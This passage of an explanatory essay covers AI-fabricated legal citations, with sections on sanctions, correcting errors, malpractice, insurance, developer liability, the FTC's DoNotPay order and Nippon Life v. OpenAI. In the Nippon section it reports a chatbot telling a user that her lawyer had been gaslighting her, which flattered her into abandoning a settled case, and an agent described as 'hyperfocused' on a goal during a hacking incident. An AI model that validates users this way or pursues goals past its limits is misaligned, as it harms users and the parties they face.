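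Sanctions did not deter some lawyers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026) describes a Pennsylvania lawyer who cited another invented case after an earlier sanction. He told the judge he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) follows a New York case in which filings with fake citations continued after a $10,000 penalty, until the judge awarded the other side $85,056. The Daily Record, a Maryland newspaper, reports that another lawyer repeated the error within months of a judge's warning. These cases get attention because the penalty failed, and a lawyer who stops after one sanction produces no second ruling. Only five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, although some of the others had little time to reoffend.

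Fines alone are probably too small to change the behaviour of a lawyer who weighs them against the cost of checking. *Gardner v. Combs*, a ruling from December 2025, put the usual range at $1,000 to $6,000. Suppose an unchecked brief has a 20% chance of containing a fake, opponents catch half of the fakes, and the fine is $5,000. The average cost of not checking is 0.2 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $500. If a full check takes $1,500 of an associate's time, the fine would have to be $15,000 for not checking to cost as much on average. Each lawyer in *Whiting* paid that amount. In *Couvrette*, Clarke worried that lawyers would treat Oregon's fixed fines for fakes as a cost worth paying, so he added the opponent's fees.

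In this calculation, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the fine. Awards like the one in *Flycatcher* help because they pay opponents for checking citations. But many lawyers who file fake citations never make the calculation, because they are in a hurry or don't understand what the AI tool does. For them, a research tool that blocks unverified citations may be more effective than any penalty.

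Published totals of penalties do not settle the question either. ComplexDiscovery counts at least $145,000 in the first quarter of 2026, but this includes Brigandi's fine from December 2025. It also lists only $250 for February, when the Fifth Circuit alone imposed $2,500 in one case. A court could get a much better measure by checking every citation in, say, 500 randomly chosen briefs each year, because the results would not depend on what opponents happened to notice.

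### Correcting an error after filing

A quick and honest response often reduces the penalty. In an Oregon trademark case, the firm Buchalter filed one fake citation and another that was nearly real. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reports that the judge imposed no formal sanction after the associate took responsibility and the firm promised training. The firm and its client also gave up the related legal fees, according to Mealey's *Attorney's Remedies Are Sufficient To Avoid AI Misuse Sanctions, Judge Says* (2025).

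Candour can also reduce a sanction when it comes late. Legal Newsline's *Pennsylvania lawyer dodges fine despite AI blunder* describes a lawyer who admitted what had happened only after the Third Circuit demanded copies of the cases he had cited. Two judges reprimanded him without a fine, partly because of his contrition, while a third wanted a monetary penalty. Oregon's Court of Appeals reduced a fine from at least $16,500 to $10,000 after a lawyer explained the error in detail and introduced new procedures. The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, suspended a lawyer from practice before it for six months and said the penalty was severe because of repeated failures of candour.

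These outcomes partly reflect the seriousness of the original error. Buchalter's filing had two bad citations, while Brigandi's had 15, in addition to the quotations. Judges also do not reward candour consistently. The partner in *Leiske* admitted the AI use the day after his opponent raised the errors, and had to pay $2,500. The Volokh Conspiracy reports the same penalty for Tricia Lindsay, a New York lawyer who never explained where her fake cases came from. The *Leiske* partner's correction was poor, however, because it removed the quotation marks from invented quotations and left the wrong descriptions of the cases in place.

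If Ms Doyle discovers a fake case in a brief she has already filed, she should take these steps.

1. Keep the evidence. Mr Pike saves the system's output, the drafts and Mr Brandt's checking record, and stops the system from drafting other filings until he knows the cause.

2. Check the whole brief against primary sources, then every other filing in the case. A lawyer who did not work on the brief should do this. One fake makes others more likely, and a second correction will look much worse than the first.

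3. Tell the client. She may need independent advice, because the firm now has its own interests to protect.

4. Tell the court and the opponent, the same day if a ruling is near. Model Rule 3.3 requires a lawyer to correct a false statement of material law that she has made to a court. The 21-day grace period is no reason to wait, because the judge can act without a motion. The letter should list each error and state that AI produced it. A request to replace the brief because of "citation errors" would hide the part that matters.

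5. Correct the argument as well as the citation. If no real case supports the proposition, she has to withdraw it. She should not assume that the judge will accept a new brief, since one told lawyers that they had no right to a "second bite at the apple".

6. Offer to pay for the time the opponent spent on the false material.

7. Answer the judge's questions completely and don't blame staff. A Colorado lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, falsely blamed an intern for fake cases before admitting that he had used ChatGPT. He received a suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days to serve.

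An accurate correction matters more than a fast one. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) describes plaintiffs who responded to the court's order in less than 12 hours with a declaration that cited at least four more nonexistent cases. The court dismissed their petition. Lawyers who disclose errors can still face possible sanctions. When a lawyer told the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware that AI had caused errors in a joint brief, the court ordered him to show why it should not sanction him.

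### When the error is in a judge's order

Judges have also issued orders containing AI errors. Julien Neals, the federal judge who withdrew an opinion in July 2025, later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT against chambers policy. In July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that named people who were not parties and misquoted state law. He first described the mistakes as clerical, then told Grassley that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity. Both judges said the documents had gone out before the usual review.

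Fake cases can also enter a court order through a lawyer's draft. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge signed a divorce order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent cases. The state's Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalise the judge.

Many judges seem to use AI, though often only occasionally. ComplexDiscovery reports a Northwestern University survey of federal judges, to which only 112 of the 502 invited replied. Of those who replied, 61.6% said they had used at least one AI tool in their work, and 22.4% used one at least weekly. Nearly half said their court's administration had not provided AI training.

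Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges, and nobody can sue them for damages over a ruling. A party can ask the judge to correct the order, or appeal. Anyone can also complain to the chief judge of the circuit, who must dismiss complaints that merely dispute a decision. If the complaint proceeds, a council of judges can censure a federal judge or temporarily stop assigning him new cases, but only Congress can remove him. These limits protect judges from pressure by disappointed litigants, but that is a weaker reason for letting a judge keep the cause of an error private. A judge who withdraws an order because of an AI error should say so in the replacement, as courts now expect of lawyers.

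If a lawyer finds a fabricated case cited in a US federal judgment against her client, she has 28 days from the entry of judgment to ask the judge to amend it, and a timely request also postpones the deadline for an appeal. In England, senior judges often send the lawyers a confidential draft so that they can point out obvious errors before the judgment becomes public. American judges could do the same for any order written with the help of AI.

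## Compensating clients and holding developers liable

When a judge fines a lawyer for citing a fake case, the client usually gets none of the money, which goes to the court or the other side. In the Jackson Hospital bankruptcy in Alabama, a lawyer at one of the largest US firms filed invented quotations, lost the motion, and then filed a request for reconsideration that contained more false citations. Her firm paid over $55,000 towards the opponent's legal fees, according to The National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours*. Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney’s AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026) reports that a Michigan lawyer who relied on invented precedents must pay damages and expenses, and that his client, a patient suing a hospital, failed to get a new trial.

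Most legal errors don't lead to a fine, because no judge sees the bad contract summary or demand letter. Courts also miss errors in the documents they see. In a California dispute over custody of a Labrador, one lawyer cited two fake cases, the opposing firm repeated them in a draft order, and the judge signed it. In the Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh said there may be thousands of AI errors in court papers that nobody has noticed. The ABA's Formal Opinion 481 (2018) requires lawyers to tell current clients about material errors, but a lawyer who never checked the work won't know about errors to report.

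### What a client has to prove

A client who does find out can sue her lawyer for negligence, which American lawyers call malpractice. She has to prove that the lawyer owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused her a loss. Duty is rarely in dispute, because lawyers owe it to all their clients. Breach means falling below the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer. This is fairly easy to prove when a citation is fake, because the lawyer can't credibly claim to have read a case that doesn't exist. It is harder to prove when the lawyer omitted a precedent, because a competent lawyer might have missed it too.

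Many claims fail on causation. The client must usually show that a competent lawyer would have got her a better result, so the court in effect tries the original dispute again, as a "case within a case". If the real precedents were all against her, she would have lost anyway and recovers nothing for the fake ones her lawyer cited. The rule keeps a client with a hopeless claim from being better off with a careless lawyer than a careful one, though it can seem harsh.

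American and English courts differ in how they compensate a client who might have lost the original case anyway. Suppose the lost claim was worth 300,000, in dollars or pounds. In an American court, a client who proves that she would probably have won normally recovers the full amount, while one who had only a 40% chance recovers nothing. An English court values the lost chance instead, so it would award 0.6 × 300,000 = 180,000 for a 60% chance and 0.4 × 300,000 = 120,000 for a 40% chance. Courts in many US states also reduce the award if the original defendant could not have paid.

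A missed deadline is therefore a much better basis for a claim than a fake citation, because missing a deadline ends the case by itself. The client must still show that the case was worth something. The client in *Flycatcher*, which lost by default because of its lawyer's false citations, would have to prove that it had a defence.

Clients seem to have brought few malpractice claims over AI so far, and no well-known judgment has awarded damages on such a claim. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026) appeared alongside a headline reporting that AI has not caused a surge in malpractice claims, though insurers are watching. The small number of claims is weak evidence that clients have suffered little harm, because a client often sues only after the original case ends, which can take years, and firms tend to settle strong claims confidentially.

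### What the lawyer's insurance covers

Malpractice insurance normally pays the client's loss and the cost of defending the claim. It usually excludes fines, court sanctions and dishonesty. Many policies do not mention AI, so an ordinary careless error in client work should be covered whether a trainee or a system made it. But a lawyer who knew that a tool invents cases and filed its output unread may face a dispute over whether she was careless or dishonest.

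Some insurers have started to exclude AI. In 2025, W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion of almost any use of AI for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These apply to general liability policies, which don't normally cover bad legal advice, so the Verisk exclusions matter less to a law firm.

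Malpractice policies usually cover claims that clients make during the policy year, regardless of when the error happened. An exclusion that a firm accepts at its next renewal could therefore remove cover for work it did last year. If a firm states on its application form that a lawyer checks all AI output, and nobody does, the insurer may also try to cancel the policy when a claim arrives.

Clients have more protection in England and Wales than in most American states, which do not require malpractice insurance. The SRA requires firms to insure and limits what insurers may exclude from the compulsory cover, and its list of permitted exclusions has no general exception for AI. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a Cleveland lawyer, Arleesha Wilson, who owes more than $647,000 in judgments for neglecting clients' matters, doing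 incompetent work and making false statements to courts. A client who wins a judgment against a lawyer with debts like these may never collect the money.

### Recovering the loss from the developer

A firm that has paid for an error may want the developer to share the cost, but its contract will usually make this difficult. Under a typical software contract, the developer supplies the product "as is", does not promise accurate answers, and tells the user to verify them. The contract also caps the developer's liability, often at the previous 12 months' fees, and excludes indirect losses such as a damages award to a client.

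Lawyers have much less freedom to protect themselves this way. Under Model Rule 1.8(h), a lawyer may not limit her malpractice liability in advance unless an independent lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. English firms may cap their liability, but not below the minimum insurance they must carry. The law firm therefore bears almost all of the loss above the developer's cap, even when the developer caused the error.

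The best time to change this is before signing. A small firm probably can't get a warranty that a language model will never be wrong, but it may be able to get narrower protections, such as a warranty that the deadline calculator reflects the law in force, notice of any change to the model, and a higher liability cap for errors the developer knew about.

After a loss, the firm can sue the developer for breach of a specific promise, or for misrepresentation if a salesperson said that the product could not invent cases. In some places it can claim a contribution from the developer, but generally only if the developer was itself liable to the client. In England, a cap on liability in the developer's standard terms must be reasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. Whichever claim the firm brings, the developer will point out that the lawyer had a duty to check the answer. The firm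 will need a record of the question, the answer and the version of the system to show that the fault was in the product.

### Whether legal software should count as a defective product

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer without a contract and, in its strict form, without proving carelessness. The main argument for applying it to legal software is that the developer controls the design, and neither a lawyer nor a client can inspect a language model for faults. The developer can also spread the cost of errors over all its customers, which a client who loses her only claim cannot do.

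The first legal obstacle is that a chatbot's answer may not count as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American appeals court refused to apply product liability to a book about mushrooms after readers became seriously ill, because their complaint was about the book's ideas. The judges suggested that they might treat software that fails to do its job differently. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed against Character.AI, a company that makes companion chatbots, over the death of a teenager.

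The kind of harm is a bigger obstacle, because a lost lawsuit is nearly always a purely financial loss. In *Moorman Manufacturing v. National Tank* (1982), the Supreme Court of Illinois held that a buyer can't use product liability to recover such losses, and many other states have a similar rule. In *Collins v. Reynard* (1992), the same court allowed clients to sue their lawyers for financial losses, so the rule protects the developer but not the lawyer. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who claims that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Unlike a client whose claim was filed too late, he has a bodily injury to sue over.

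The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. But it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for financial loss alone, so it would not help someone who missed the deadline for a legal claim.

Even where the law allowed such claims, a court would have to decide what counts as a defect. Every language model makes some mistakes, so treating each one as a defect would make the developer an insurer of every case its customers lose. Prices would rise, and some companies would stop offering legal help to people who have no lawyer. A better test is whether the developer left out a reasonable safeguard. Under that test, a research tool would be defective if it printed a citation without checking whether it exists in the tool's own database, since the developer could have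 fixed that with little effort, but not if it gave a defensible but losing answer to an open question.

### The order against DoNotPay

Consumer protection law avoids most of these problems because it deals with what a company promised. DoNotPay advertised its online service as "the world's first robot lawyer" and at one time charged $36 every two months. According to the *Complaint* filed by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, DoNotPay offered "ironclad" demand letters and said that its service could check a business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address. It also displayed praise that it attributed to the *Los Angeles Times*, although a high-school student had written it for the newspaper's site for young people.

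According to the FTC, DoNotPay never tested whether its service performed like a human lawyer. Its employees had not tested the quality of most of the legal documents and advice, and it had not hired lawyers to do so. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault only had to provide a short phrase about the incident. The service then produced a half-page letter containing that phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the consequences of refusing. Subscribers complained that the service had ignored important legal issues and written documents they couldn't use.

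DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 14 January 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that a service works like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, such as tests by qualified people using methods the profession accepts. The order lasts at least 20 years. DoNotPay told Gizmodo that the case concerned a few hundred customers and services it had discontinued long ago.

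The FTC may use the money for refunds, but refunding a subscription does not make up for a lost legal claim. The order restricts DoNotPay's marketing more than its products, so the company could still offer an untested letter generator if it described it honestly. FTC Commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote in *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) that relying on the service's documents could have "ruinous consequences". But he pointed out that Congress has not given the FTC power to regulate AI as such, and doubted that aggressively defending lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company sold accurate legal advice.

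### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The best-known lawsuit over legal advice from a chatbot was brought by the user's opponent, the insurer Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. Graciela Dela Torre had sued Nippon over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up any further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she could not. The National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) gives Nippon's account of what happened next. She gave the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it agreed that he had dismissed her concerns. She fired her lawyers and made at least 44 filings with ChatGPT's help, one of which cited an invented case. A judge refused to reopen her first lawsuit, but by then she had started another.

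In its complaint of 4 March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) alleges that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the court process, and practised law without a licence. The insurer wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order to stop OpenAI practising law in Illinois.

To win its claim over the settlement, Nippon must show that OpenAI knew about the contract and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. Nippon argues that OpenAI knew because Dela Torre told ChatGPT. OpenAI replied in May that ChatGPT is a tool and not a "person", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026). It also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT, and that the judge in her case should decide whether her arguments were proper. The Law Reporters'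 *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI also said its users agree not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice.

Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, finds it inconsistent for OpenAI to promote ChatGPT as a help to people without lawyers while describing it as a mere predictor of words. Nippon responds that a company is responsible for its tool under product liability law. It also cites OpenAI's report on a hacking incident, which described AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. OpenAI's two positions are compatible, though, because a tool such as a calculator can be useful without knowing anything. Nippon cannot show that OpenAI, as a company, intended to break this particular contract just by pointing to one incident in which software pursued a goal.

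The licensing claim does not depend on intent in the same way, but Nippon made an odd choice of statute. Illinois has a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services, but Kalish points out that Nippon relied on an older law aimed at unlicensed individuals. Nippon's three claims also do not include product liability, so the product liability argument can support them only by analogy.

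Nippon can at least point to a financial loss. In *MillerKing v. DoNotPay* (2023), another federal judge in Illinois dismissed a law firm's claim over unlicensed practice because the firm could not show that the service had harmed it. The court had not decided Nippon's case by 9 October 2026. Even if Nippon wins, the money will compensate an insurer for extra legal costs. A user who lost a good claim because of ChatGPT would still have to overcome OpenAI's terms of use and the rule on financial loss. Since 29 October 2025, those terms have also prohibited using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, which gives OpenAI another defence. The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026) reports that the ban extends to drafting court documents.

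### Acting on the system itself

A fine can change how a lawyer behaves because she wants to avoid another one, and colleagues who read about it may start checking every case they cite. A language model has nothing to lose, so a penalty has to influence the developer, who can change the model. This would hold even if a court accepted that software can act with intent.

Withdrawal, by contrast, works better on software than on people. When a developer withdraws a faulty version, its errors stop at every firm that uses it, whereas a regulator that suspends Ms Hale may leave her colleagues making the same mistake. A correction can also last, provided the developer adds the failed example to the tests that every later version must pass.

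A suspension should cover only the function that failed. If a system gets filing deadlines wrong, switching off its deadline calculator is enough. Nippon's proposed order would stop all legal help from OpenAI in Illinois, including correct answers to people who can't afford a lawyer. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers, so an order like that could affect many of them.

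The developer should have to pass a new test before the function returns to service. The questions must be new, because a developer that knows them in advance can correct those answers without fixing the fault. An independent tester should choose the questions at random, using the same sample sizes as for contract summaries.

Licensing the software is less promising. ChatGPT scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, as Nippon Life Insurance Company of America notes in its complaint, but lawyers have still cited cases it invented in court filings. A licence would also apply to a particular version, and developers release new ones every few months. Licensing the company that provides the service, as the SRA does, avoids this problem, although it doesn't cover a general chatbot that millions of people also use for other things.

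Incident reporting would cost little and could prevent a great deal of harm. A single wrong deadline looks like one lawyer's mistake, and only someone who receives reports from many firms can see that a system caused it. Firms will hesitate to report errors that clients could use against them. American aviation has addressed a similar problem by protecting pilots from some penalties if they promptly report their unintentional violations. A legal scheme could likewise protect lawyers from some professional discipline while leaving clients free to sue. Reports would have to omit anything that identifies the client.

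A compensation fund could help people who have no lawyer to sue. American states already run funds for clients, but these generally repay money that lawyers stole, not losses from careless work. Suppose AI services handle 200,000 matters a year, one in 2,000 goes wrong, and the average loss is $20,000. The fund would pay 100 people a total of $2 million, so a levy of $10 per matter would cover it before administrative costs. A flat levy would charge careful and careless developers the same, so the fund should charge more to those whose systems cause more claims. The fund would also have to decide which claimants would have won their cases without the error, which is expensive relative to an average loss of $20,000.

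### Lawyer, firm or developer

| | Which errors they can prevent | Whether they can pay | What they can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Errors in her own matters, by checking | Often not, without insurance | Mistakes that show up when she compares the output with its source |
| Firm | Repeated errors, by testing the system and giving staff time to check | Usually, if it is insured | Patterns across its own matters |
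| Developer | Faults that affect every customer | A large company can, a start-up may not | Patterns across all customers, if they report errors |

In this invented example, Mrs Vane has an injury claim worth $300,000, which she would almost certainly have won. The system tells Ms Doyle that she has three years to file it, but the legislature has cut the period to two. Ms Doyle is supposed to work out every deadline herself. Working this one out would have taken five minutes and cost $25, but she was in a hurry and trusted the system. She files after 30 months, and the judge dismisses the claim.

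If Ms Doyle practised alone with no insurance and $60,000 in savings, Mrs Vane could collect at most a fifth of her loss. Ms Doyle's firm has insurance with a $25,000 deductible, so the firm pays $25,000 and the insurer pays the other $275,000. Mrs Vane keeps $200,000 if her new lawyer takes a third. That is $100,000 less than the claim's full value, although she might have paid a similar fee in the original case.

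She probably can't recover anything from the developer, because she has no contract with it and her loss is financial. The firm pays the developer $12,000 a year and agreed to cap the developer's liability at one year's fees, so it can recover at most $12,000, or 4% of the loss. If she had relied on a $20-a-month chatbot subscription with the same kind of cap, she could claim at most $240.

In this one matter, it makes sense to hold Ms Doyle and her firm responsible, because she could have prevented the error for $25 and the firm can pay. That conclusion changes if the same outdated rule costs one client at each of 40 firms $300,000. The clients then lose $12 million in total, while the developer's liability is capped at $480,000 (40 × $12,000).

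Suppose the developer could prevent this by paying someone $100,000 a year to track new legislation, and that without them there is a 10% chance each year of an error on this scale. The expected loss to clients is $1.2 million a year, so the job is well worth paying for. But the developer's expected liability is only $48,000 a year, so it has little financial reason to hire anyone, apart from the risk of losing customers.

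Capped liability would be enough to change that. With a cap of $25,000 per firm, the developer's expected liability would reach 0.1 × 40 × $25,000 = $100,000, the cost of the job. If only a quarter of the firms made a claim, the cap would have to be $100,000. A sensible arrangement would have the firm compensate the client first, so that she doesn't have to argue about whose fault it was, and then let the firm recover a meaningful share from the developer when the fault was in the system.

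The developer should also have to warn its other customers as soon as one firm reports such a fault. If Ms Doyle's deadline was the first to pass and the other 39 firms still had time to file, a prompt warning could save their clients up to $11.7 million.
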